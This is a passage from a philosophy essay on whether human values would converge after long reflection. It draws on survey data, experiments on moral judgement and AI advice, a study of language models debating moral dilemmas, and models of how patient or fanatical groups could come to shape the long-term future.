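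MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought considers this trend as a possible reason to expect convergence, but people can all move in the same direction without getting any closer together. The survey's organisers describe countries' relative positions as "astoundingly stable".

Testing whether countries are converging requires looking at the spread between them as well as the average. Forty of the survey's questions about values appeared in all seven rounds, and 76 countries took part in at least two rounds, with about 406,000 people answering between 1981 and 2022. The countries' average answers tended to move further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, but the overall effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a country's distance from the world's median answer grew by about 0.003 from one round to the next.

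Countries diverged much more on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between them grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn to be obedient. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest surveys, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike.

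Income doesn't explain the whole pattern. Canada and Hong Kong both had an income per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap in acceptance grew by half.

Daniel could reply that Hong Kong is only delayed. Suppose two countries are both moving from 0.3 to 0.8, but one starts thirty years before the other. The gap between them widens, stays wide for a while and then closes, and anyone who stopped measuring after thirty years would report divergence. The timing of the change gives this reply some support. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. We would expect this pattern if the latecomers were about to catch up, but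 also if the countries had settled into a lasting disagreement. A delay also doesn't easily explain why Pakistan moved the other way on obedience.

The survey records people's answers to short questions, and each round questions different people. Those answers depend on upbringing, religion and politics at least as much as on reflection, so countries' answers could diverge even if their citizens' idealised values were identical. The survey therefore undermines only Daniel's hope that values are already converging by themselves.

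### Why moral views have changed

The trend looks more impressive over several centuries. Huemer, the realist who compares moral knowledge with mathematics, points out that people in nearly every country have turned against slavery, torture and racial segregation, and in favour of democracy and votes for women. He thinks slavery ended because it was unjust and people came to see this as they overcame their biases. If he is right, later people will presumably discover whatever moral truths we are still missing.

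Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral agreement has grown, but argues that agreement supports realism only if people came across a sound argument, recognised that it was sound, and changed their minds because of it. He calls other causes of agreement "arational" and finds many of them.

Some of these influences operate within moral argument itself. A good speaker can win people over with a bad argument, and audiences tend to concede more to speakers they find attractive. People may also give way because they are afraid of standing out. Hassan cites a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. At first they saw very different movements, but their reports grew more alike when they had to describe the movements to a group. They can't have been discovering how far the light had moved, because it only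 appeared to move. People have also often argued on unequal terms, for example when one side had occupied the other's land and controlled its schools.

Agreement can also spread without argument. More and more people wear the same brands of trainers, but nobody thinks this is the result of reasoning. A football team needs all its players to wear the same colour, though it hardly matters which. Communities may sometimes want a shared morality for similar reasons. Rulers have also paid or pressed people to conform. From the seventh century, Islamic states required non-Muslims to pay a special tax in return for protection, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Later generations grew up with that outlook and believed it sincerely.

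MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more recent example. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president had a revelation that plural marriage should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval is genuine, so an opinion poll today couldn't show that federal pressure helped cause it.

Huemer's answer is that local stories like these can't explain a worldwide pattern. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if conquest in one country, fashion in another and fear of the neighbours in a third had all pushed people towards the same liberal values. This seems right as far as it goes, but a worldwide pattern could have a worldwide cause other than moral truth. Hassan mentions the theory that norms survive better when they fit emotions that nearly all human beings share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three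 more possibilities:

- There may have been one great wave of liberal values that could easily have been a different wave. If China had industrialised first, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now admire the worldwide spread of collective or authoritarian values.
- Industrial and post-industrial economies may favour liberal and egalitarian values, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer.
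- Globalisation may reward countries for having similar values, since this makes trade easier and war less likely.

Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to defeat the realist's argument. That is too quick, because a possible explanation weakens a rival only to the extent that it is plausible. It would be surprising if two centuries of argument against slavery had contributed nothing to its abolition, and a realist needs only some of the credit to go to reasons. But Hassan is right that realists would have to show this by studying what actually changed people's minds, and can't read it off from the fact that they now agree. (He limits his argument to ordinary people, and says that it doesn't obviously apply to agreement among moral philosophers.)

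Even a subjectivist who likes modern values needs to know whether whatever produced them will continue. If people gave up slavery because they thought about it, further thought may lead to further improvements. If values improved because industrial economies reward tolerance, the improvement could stop or reverse when the economy changes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to change it drastically by making human labour worthless. If modern values spread mainly through military victory, a different victor would have left a different consensus.

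### How much progress there has been

People who judge the past by modern values will find that values have improved over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that values have trended towards modern ones by definition, and that whatever produced modern values also produced the people who now approve of them. Someone in 2400 could look back on a very different history and approve of it just as much.

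The record also looks worse from some modern moral views than from others. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a total utilitarian, who counts every additional happy life as a gain. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian might see the shift to small families as an enormous loss, though most people hardly think of it as a moral matter.

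Ruth's more obvious complaint is that factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Many of the groups whose treatment has improved since 1900 brought about much of that improvement themselves by organising, protesting and going on strike, which farmed animals can't do however long civilisation lasts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many future moral questions to have the same difficulty. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy serving us, but doing so might still be wrong. People who are never born can't complain either, so nobody will protest on their behalf if a civilisation chooses to create too few people. Even if protest has driven moral progress so far, Daniel needs something else to drive the rest.

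### Agreement among people who have hardly moved

People already agree that health is better than sickness and that torturing children is wrong. Daniel might see this as a sign that humanity is most of the way to convergence. But if reflection is a random walk, in which people drift further apart the longer they reflect, their current agreement may not mean that they are converging.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may only show that they started with similar views. Two people who leave the same lamp post are still close together after each walks 10 metres, but after 100 miles they could be in different counties. Later people might move much further from their starting views, especially if they can enhance their minds, copy themselves into computers, or take advice from AI systems with different training and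 personalities.

This doesn't show that reflection is a random walk. We would expect about as much agreement today if reflection led everyone to the same values, because people who had only just begun to reflect would still be close to their shared starting point. Present agreement is therefore hardly evidence for either hypothesis. A better test is whether people who have reflected a great deal agree more than people who haven't, or at least whether they come to agree more as they continue to reflect.

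### What professional philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the answers of 1,785 academic philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited to take part in late 2020. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one view, and some gave other answers.

| Question | Views accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
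| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is moral realism true? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Do moral judgements necessarily motivate? | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals? | Yes 48%; no, but eating animal products is 26%; neither is 18% |

(Virtue ethics starts from what makes a good character. Deontology holds that duties can forbid an act even when it would have the best results.)

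Most of these people had a similar education, have thought about such questions for decades, and read one another's work. Yet no general theory of ethics has majority support among them. They also disagree widely on some of the questions that would divide Priya and Tom. About 44 per cent of those asked favoured an objective list theory of wellbeing, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Another 18 per cent thought wellbeing is getting what one wants, and 11 per cent thought it lies in pleasure or other experiences. Roughly 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that fish are conscious, and 38 per cent said the same of future AI systems.

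Philosophers agree much more on some practical questions. About three-quarters opposed capital punishment, and 77 per cent would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that could give them a wonderful but illusory life. Parfit hoped that rival theories would lead to the same verdicts, and to some extent they do. But philosophers are split almost evenly on eating meat, and specialists in normative ethics were only slightly more likely to oppose it than philosophers in general, at 49 per cent against 45. If expert reflection reliably led to Ruth's view of animals, we would expect a bigger difference.

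Some of the same people had also taken a survey in 2009, so Bourget and Chalmers could compare their answers over time. Support for most views in this group had changed by less than 2 percentage points relative to their rivals, though virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers don't often change their minds. However, these are net changes, so switches in opposite directions would cancel out. Still, eleven more years of thinking don't seem to have drawn the group towards any single theory.

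Comparing specialists with everyone else can also be misleading. In the same survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Perhaps studying the arguments convinced them, but people who already believe in God are also more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, a person might become an ethicist *because* she cares about animals. Professional life may also distort which views philosophers defend, since they can build careers on unusual positions but may lose friends over shocking ones.

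The majority for realism could matter to Ruth, who thought realism only 20 per cent likely. If she accepted the philosophers' figure of 62 per cent, survival work would come out ahead in the worked example even if people had only an 11 per cent chance of finding the moral truth and acting on it. But she should be careful about adopting that figure, because philosophers use "realism" broadly. When the survey offered more detailed options, about 25 per cent chose a view on which moral facts are unlike any natural facts, 28 per cent identified moral facts with natural facts, and 20 per cent chose constructivism, which usually makes morality depend on the standpoint of agents. Some self-described realists may not believe in the kind of moral truth that would lead all minds to agree.

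### Expertise, order and framing

Even if philosophers disagree about theories, they might be better than other people at ignoring plainly irrelevant details. Ruth's verdict on a case shouldn't depend on whether she heard it before or after another. If it does, her idealised values might also depend on accidents, unless reflection removes the effect.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree, and even affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

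In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five. In the *switch* case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other case, someone either pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar or pulls a lever that drops one person into its path.

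Most people think it is worse to kill one person to save five by pushing than by flipping a switch, but the order in which they consider the cases affects their judgment. When participants considered the switch first, 24 per cent rated the two cases the same, compared with 45 per cent when they considered it second. When a lever replaced the push, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. Participants who had just condemned the push or the lever seem to have carried their disapproval over to the switch.

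The participants also faced a choice about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read the same outcomes described as deaths. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of the philosophers took the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

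Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect before answering, by thinking about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after each case. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases as the others, with a median of 98 seconds for the first one. Reflection changed their answers, as only 39 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54 per cent of those given no special instructions. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disease case affected them just as much as they affected the other participants.

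The order effect was also no smaller for philosophers who already knew these problems, who called themselves experts on them, or who said their opinions had been stable for some time. Among ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups might be due to chance.

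(Perhaps the participants had a good reason to respond to the wording. If "200 will be saved" means *at least* 200, the safe programme really is more attractive when described in that way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second case that people saw, and it didn't.)

The evidence about general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 per cent after seeing them in the other. The 2015 experiment found no such difference, but philosophers' views about whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them at a distance did depend on whether they had read about the push or the lever.

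A minute and a half is not much time for reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise wouldn't be swayed much by order or framing, even though they found no sign of this. Unlike the participants, a future person with an AI adviser could reflect many times, with the cases in every possible order, and compare the results. She would then know which of her judgements depended on the order, though there may be no neutral order that reveals what she really thinks.

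An effect like this may have affected the philosophers' own survey. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers who first said they wouldn't push a man off a footbridge were then more likely to refuse to use the switch as well. Among those who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the biggest change was a 5.9-point move towards refusing to use the switch. The footbridge question was new in 2020, so some of those philosophers may have changed their answer because they were asked about the footbridge too.

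### Language models that debate moral dilemmas

If future people reflect with the help of AI advisers, their conclusions may depend on how those advisers reach agreement with each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied this with three language models, since replaced by newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided human readers on the online forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

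In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations, and answered again for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement. Depending on the pair, the models agreed straight away on 53 to 66 per cent of the dilemmas and still disagreed at the end on 9 to 17 per cent. GPT rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, while Gemini did so in 41 per cent of them.

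In the other format, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT became very compliant. When it answered after Claude, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90 per cent of the dilemmas. When Claude answered after GPT, they agreed in the first round on only 40 per cent, a lower rate than when neither could see the other's answer.

When all three models took turns, they reached a consensus on virtually every dilemma, but the verdict they agreed on could depend on the order in which they answered. If GPT went first and Claude last, the group cleared the person who had told the story in more than 70 per cent of cases. That effect disappeared when Claude went second. Like the people watching Sherif's light, the models had partly been responding to one another, but an observer who saw only the final verdicts might think they had discovered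 the right answers.

Some results suggest that the models did more than conform. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model to identify the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the values in two models' explanations grew by 30 to 60 per cent when the models moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. So the models that changed their verdicts often changed their reasons as well. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have borrowed the other side's reasons to explain a verdict they had adopted anyway.

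Making the models more willing to change their verdicts didn't always help them agree. When the experimenters told them that reaching consensus was as important as being right, all three changed their verdicts more often but didn't reach consensus more often. The experimenters also ran each debate only once, so some individual verdicts might have been different on a second run.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in debates with the three main models. The smaller version failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 per cent of its debates, and the larger, with almost nine times as many parameters, failed in 8 to 15 per cent. This doesn't show that models' values become more alike as they become more capable, because the smaller version may simply have been too weak to keep track of an argument. It changed its verdict more often than any other model, sometimes without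 ever settling on one.

Even if the most capable models did share nearly all their values, similar training could explain this without good reasons having persuaded them. Their developers train them on much of the same human writing and then shape them into polite assistants for similar customers, so we would learn more about their training than about ethics from their agreement. Agreement would be much stronger evidence that good reasons lead to shared values if the models had learnt from very different writings, or if their developers had deliberately given them different values and then let them argue.

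## Whether people would reflect and act on the result

Even if AI advisers with very different training came to agree about ethics because good reasons had persuaded them, Daniel would still be relying on people to reflect without ruling out conclusions they might dislike, and then to adopt the result and want to act on it. Those people would also need the power to carry it out while the decision was still open.

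Some people who read drafts of the Forethought essay thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what is good, come to want it and mostly achieve it. Although a dictator would certainly have the power to do this, he might never ask what is good, or he might learn the answer and not change what he does.

Ruth earlier gave later people an even chance of finding the moral truth, if there is one, and acting on it. This is more optimistic than it sounds, because even if open reflection always finds the truth, each of the three steps must be about 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If each is only 60 per cent likely, the chance that all three succeed is 22 per cent. With her 20 per cent confidence in realism, the chance of convergence on the moral truth then falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, below the worked example's break-even point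 of 6.5 per cent.

### Refusing to reflect, or rejecting the result

Ruth may suspect that after countless years of thought she would give the money for her partner's birthday present to strangers, but she may still buy him the book. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, assume that their present views would survive it, or see their reflective selves as alien creatures whose advice they didn't want.

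Other people would accept reflection within limits. An environmentalist might ask an AI adviser how best to protect wilderness, but not whether wilderness matters. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it. If Ruth and Marcus did the same, better advice would make each more effective without bringing their values any closer. Someone who only wants a pleasant life has no particular use for a theory of the good, even if everyone's advisers agree on one.

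Perhaps Ruth's reflective self could persuade her by explaining the arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work, and compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince Ruth after a million years, with a much better mind, may not convince her now. She could instead improve her mind gradually, so that she could follow each step. But she would have to want to start, and she might reasonably worry about who she would become.

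Personality surveys give some idea of how much people want to improve morally. *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020) surveyed 800 people about how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and 958 people who knew them well about how much they wanted the first group to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits less relevant to morality, such as anxiety and sociability. This held after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait people already had.

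Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, found something similar among 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults. On average, people wanted more of all 24 good traits studied, but they wanted bravery, creativity and zest more than fairness, kindness or honesty. How much a trait contributes to well-being best explained the pattern. Once the researchers allowed for this, a trait's moral value no longer predicted how much people wanted to change it.

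So people don't seem to be against becoming better, but they are keener on becoming happier. Many of these participants had signed up for a course to increase their well-being or visited a website to learn about their strengths, so they may be unusually interested in self-improvement. Wanting to be kinder is also different from wanting to find out whether kindness matters as much as one thinks. People usually wanted more of the traits they lacked, but the most spiritual people were the ones who most wanted to become more spiritual. If people choose how to change according to wishes like that, religious and non-religious people will move further apart.

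### Taking advice without reflecting

People take moral advice from AI, at least on small matters. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning it would sell for $300 online. Each participant read advice favouring either the selfish or the altruistic option, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a philosopher made no clear difference.

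In a second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, talked to an AI adviser about other problems, and then judged the same dilemma again after seeing the adviser's advice on it. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the adviser to be useless when discussing the other problems. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. These participants noticed how bad the advice was, but the adviser's later advice on the dilemma swayed them as much as it swayed the other half. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

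Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge the AI's answers one at a time and defer to those that seem good enough. This is partly encouraging for Daniel, because people might adopt a wise adviser's conclusions without having to follow its reasoning, though they might adopt a foolish adviser's conclusions in the same way. In the second experiment, selfish advice changed people's answers by an average of 22 points and altruistic advice by 15. The difference may only mean that most people already leaned towards the altruistic option and had less room to move in that direction, but it doesn't suggest that people are more receptive to demanding advice.

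People also defer much more easily over $100 than over their religion or their children. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than humans and trusted them less for it. If future advisers conclude that everyone should count equally, that may be the advice people are least willing to take.

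### How moral realism could widen the gap

Realism gives the best reason to hope that reflecting minds would agree, but it makes the second step harder. Ruth's idealised values develop from what she already cares about, but the moral truth may be unconnected to anything she cares about.

Suppose the moral truth is that human beings should stop having children and leave the galaxy to trillions of tiny, blissful minds. According to internalism, anyone who sincerely believed this would feel at least some motivation to do it. That seems good for Daniel, but people can often see where an argument is heading. Someone who loves the idea of grandchildren has a reason to stop listening before the argument moves them, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. AI advisers could make this easier, because a person could tell an adviser to keep quiet about anything that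 might make them want to give up their family, and to help with everything else. Internalism also implies only *some* motivation, so people who did learn the truth might still care more about grandchildren.

There is experimental evidence that some people avoid inconvenient knowledge, though fewer than one might fear. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) asked people to choose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a charity. In one version, participants saw all the amounts. In another, they saw only their own and had to choose whether to reveal the charity's. They knew there was an even chance that the option that paid them more would also pay the charity more.

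About 23 per cent chose not to look. Across the two versions, 17 per cent of participants were generous when they saw everything but selfish when they could stay ignorant. Another 61 per cent were generous both times, 19 per cent were selfish both times, and 3 per cent were generous only when they could stay ignorant.

But selfishness wasn't the only reason for not looking. When participants divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20 per cent still left some of the amounts hidden. Even when there was no hard choice to avoid, because one option was better for one charity and the same for the other, 13 per cent didn't look. Some people apparently dislike difficult trade-offs, and some weren't paying attention. About one participant in ten avoided looking only when their own money was at stake, and two-thirds looked every time.

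Daniel can take some comfort from this, but the experiment is only a rough guide. The participants were avoiding a fact about a donation rather than a moral truth, and knowing it could cost them only a little money. People might try much harder to stay ignorant of a truth that could change their whole lives.

If externalism is true, people don't even need to avoid learning the moral truth. They might agree that the galaxy should go to the tiny minds and still keep it for themselves, just as many people agree that they ought to give more to charity and don't. Even if most people happen to want to do what is right, as an externalist can say, this desire would have to outweigh nearly everything else they want, and today it rarely does. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about ethics and keen to learn more. People like various things,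 including their own power, and want more of them.

### Whether richer people would give more

Perhaps even a weak desire to do good would be enough. After AI has automated the economy, the people who decide what happens may be millions or billions of times richer than anyone is today. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and the selfish ones are usually easier to satisfy. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, while the thousandth person helped needs help as much as the first did. So as people get richer, they will probably eventually spend most of their money on others.

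An invented example shows how well this could work. Suppose spending *c* pounds on himself is worth ln *c* to Marcus, and giving away *g* pounds is worth *g*/1,000,000. The next pound he spends on himself is then worth 1/*c*, so if he is living on £10,000, he values it a hundred times as much as a pound for others. Once he spends £1 million on himself, the two are worth the same, and he gives away any money beyond that. With £1 million he gives nothing, with £10 million he gives 90 per cent, and with £1 billion 99.9 per cent.

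The example depends on all of Marcus's selfish wants running out. Suppose he also likes shrines to himself, and each pound he spends on them is worth two millionths to him. He then stops ordinary spending at £500,000, puts the rest into shrines, and never gives anything, however rich he becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several selfish wants that might never run out. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have, which no amount of wealth can provide for everyone.

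They accept that very rich people would favour the desires that are hardest to satisfy fully. But these desires may not be altruistic, and even altruistic desires may be mistaken. A very rich Marcus might give 99.9 per cent of his fortune to planting forests full of foxes.

They also point out that the very rich don't give away much now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. If this earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that return. Within rich countries, the share of income that people give may even fall as they get richer.

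These figures are only weak evidence against the argument, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. Billionaires keep most of the other 94 per cent invested rather than spending it on themselves, and some may plan to give it away later. They are also poor compared with how rich people who owned galaxies would be. Still, many of them must already be rich enough that another house or yacht makes little difference to them, and most don't give away nearly everything they earn.

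The future also may not stay rich enough for the argument to apply. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that wealth per person can't grow forever if people can get only so much from a fixed stock of resources. Population could then catch up until most people were struggling to survive, as they were before the industrial revolution. Assadi also points out that people's tendency to become satisfied is a feature of modern human psychology that could change. Some future minds might always want more for themselves, and getting richer wouldn't make them generous.

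### Whether patient people would inherit the future

Individuals may not need to become more altruistic if altruists gradually gain influence. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience in the long run. Investors who care about the distant future save more and end up wealthier. Reinvesting a 5 per cent return makes an investment about 130 times larger after a century, while spending the return each year leaves it at its original size. People who care about later generations may have more children to influence them, and those who care about government a century from now will work on that rather than on winning today's arguments.

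Christiano argues that a person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a person who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to gather resources first and spend them later. If both plan equally well, selection favours neither. He thinks selection hasn't worked this way so far because animals, including humans, seldom plan very far ahead, and because children don't reliably share their parents' values. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, since each new generation of staff pulls them back towards what most people value. Machines that could plan well and pass on their values exactly would remove these obstacles.

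So the result depends on what patient people want. Christiano thinks people's values about the far future are mostly altruistic. When people think about distant times, they tend to make judgements that others would praise, and they rarely want to spend much of civilisation's resources on themselves. Even people who care especially about their own nation or species usually want its members to flourish, which he considers a fairly small distortion of wanting everyone to flourish. He expects that, by his own standards, a bargain among humanity's long-term values would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that he mostly knows academics and intellectuals.

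If he is right, a future without convergence would be worth about a tenth of the best one by his standards. In the worked example, that was enough to favour Daniel's project even with no chance of convergence. But if the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, a small distortion could eliminate far more than nine-tenths of the value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that patience can help selfish people who care as much about their own distant future as about tomorrow, or people with a misguided ideology. Later benefits may even matter less than earlier ones, in which case selection would favour people who are wrong about this.

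Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with the *replicator equation*, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing groups change. If *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which it spreads, and *m* is the average rate across the whole population, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*f* − *m*).

A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly. Crawford calls people who care strongly about the future "longtermists", and those who also roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists". He proves that if everyone else is short-sighted and the aligned longtermists always spread faster, their share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

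They may take a long time to spread. Suppose they start at 1 per cent and spread 10 per cent faster than everyone else. Crawford says they reach 5 per cent within 7 steps, but by his equation they reach only 2 per cent by then and need about 17 steps to reach 5 per cent. They need about 46 steps to reach half, or roughly 460 years if a step is a decade.

Patient people who don't share Christiano's values are a more serious problem. Crawford adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2 per cent but spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the aligned longtermists and 1 for everyone else. The table shows the shares the equation gives.

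| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | almost 0% |

The aligned longtermists' share rises twentyfold in the first eight steps but later falls. As the fanatics spread, they raise the average rate, and once it passes 1.5, the aligned longtermists are below average. Someone who measured only the first eight steps would probably expect the aligned longtermists to win.

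Crawford admits that no group of fanatics is likely to keep such an advantage for long. Fanatical movements have often spread quickly in times of fear and then collapsed. In another of his examples, the aligned longtermists start at 5 per cent of the population and ten fanatical groups make up the rest. In each period, one fanatical group spreads faster than the aligned longtermists, at a rate of 2, while the other nine have a rate of only 0.8. The fastest group changes each time, so none keeps its advantage and the aligned longtermists win. The model therefore shows only that Christiano needs his side to spread faster on average than *every* rival over the long run, not that fanatics will take over. Nobody knows whether his side will spread that fast.

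A group's influence also depends on how its members act, not only on its size. Careful, cooperative people may be better at achieving their goals, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence critics. The people most willing to reflect may also be the slowest to act. Crawford argues that aligned longtermists have good reasons to hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible. They care about how much is at stake, they know their plans may backfire, and they aren't sure they would endorse their present values after reflection. Short-sighted people have fewer such worries and can still change the distant future by accident, for instance by reshaping an institution for their own benefit.

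In the comments on his post, Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that his argument hadn't addressed this. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle the transition well, but he wasn't 90 per cent sure.

### What could stop reflection from deciding anything

People might reflect openly and want to act on the result, but only after somebody else has made the important decisions. If a government divides up the galaxies in the first decades of space travel, later generations might be unable to undo the division, even if everyone agrees it was terrible. Such an early lock-in would also cut short Christiano's selection for patience. In Crawford's first example, if the decision comes after seven decades, only 2 per cent of the people making it are aligned longtermists.

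Ideas can also spread for reasons other than being true. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine ideas so contagious that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them, and that discourage people from ever changing their minds. For example, people who came to believe that doubt is a disease would have a reason to avoid arguments that might change their minds. Such ideas needn't be about ethics. People with excellent values could still ruin the future if they all came to believe, wrongly, that their computers were conscious.

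The experiments with AI advice suggest that absurd reasons may put people off. But a bad idea could still spread if it sounded sensible and came from an adviser that everyone used.

Finally, competition may determine the future without anyone deciding on it. Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks this happened with the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen their way of life for the whole species, but nobody was in a position to make that choice.

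Competition could also change people's values. If digital minds can copy and modify themselves, the ones that work hardest may multiply fastest, and over time they might lose any interests that don't help them work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious. Civilisations that used every resource to spread further through space could likewise displace those that didn't. By the time anyone could stop the competition and reflect, it would already have changed who was left to reflect and what they valued.

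Assadi thinks there are three ways to avoid this. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but make life worse. Without one, states might cooperate closely enough to achieve the same thing, as they did to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them.

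If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong advantage for defence, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't estimate these probabilities. Someone who put them at 60, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least an 18 per cent chance of an evolutionary future if humanity survives. To get the lower bound under 1 per cent, they would need to think each safeguard about 79 per cent likely, even if the ones before it had failed. Few people have good grounds for so much confidence. But the formula also assumes that competition would determine everything without these safeguards, which may be false. Assadi himself notes that many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil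 fuels.

Convergence would make an evolutionary future less likely, because people who want the same things have less reason to compete and find it easier to cooperate. But they might not converge in time. If reflection takes a thousand years and competition transforms people in a hundred, Daniel can't count on reflection to prevent that transformation.

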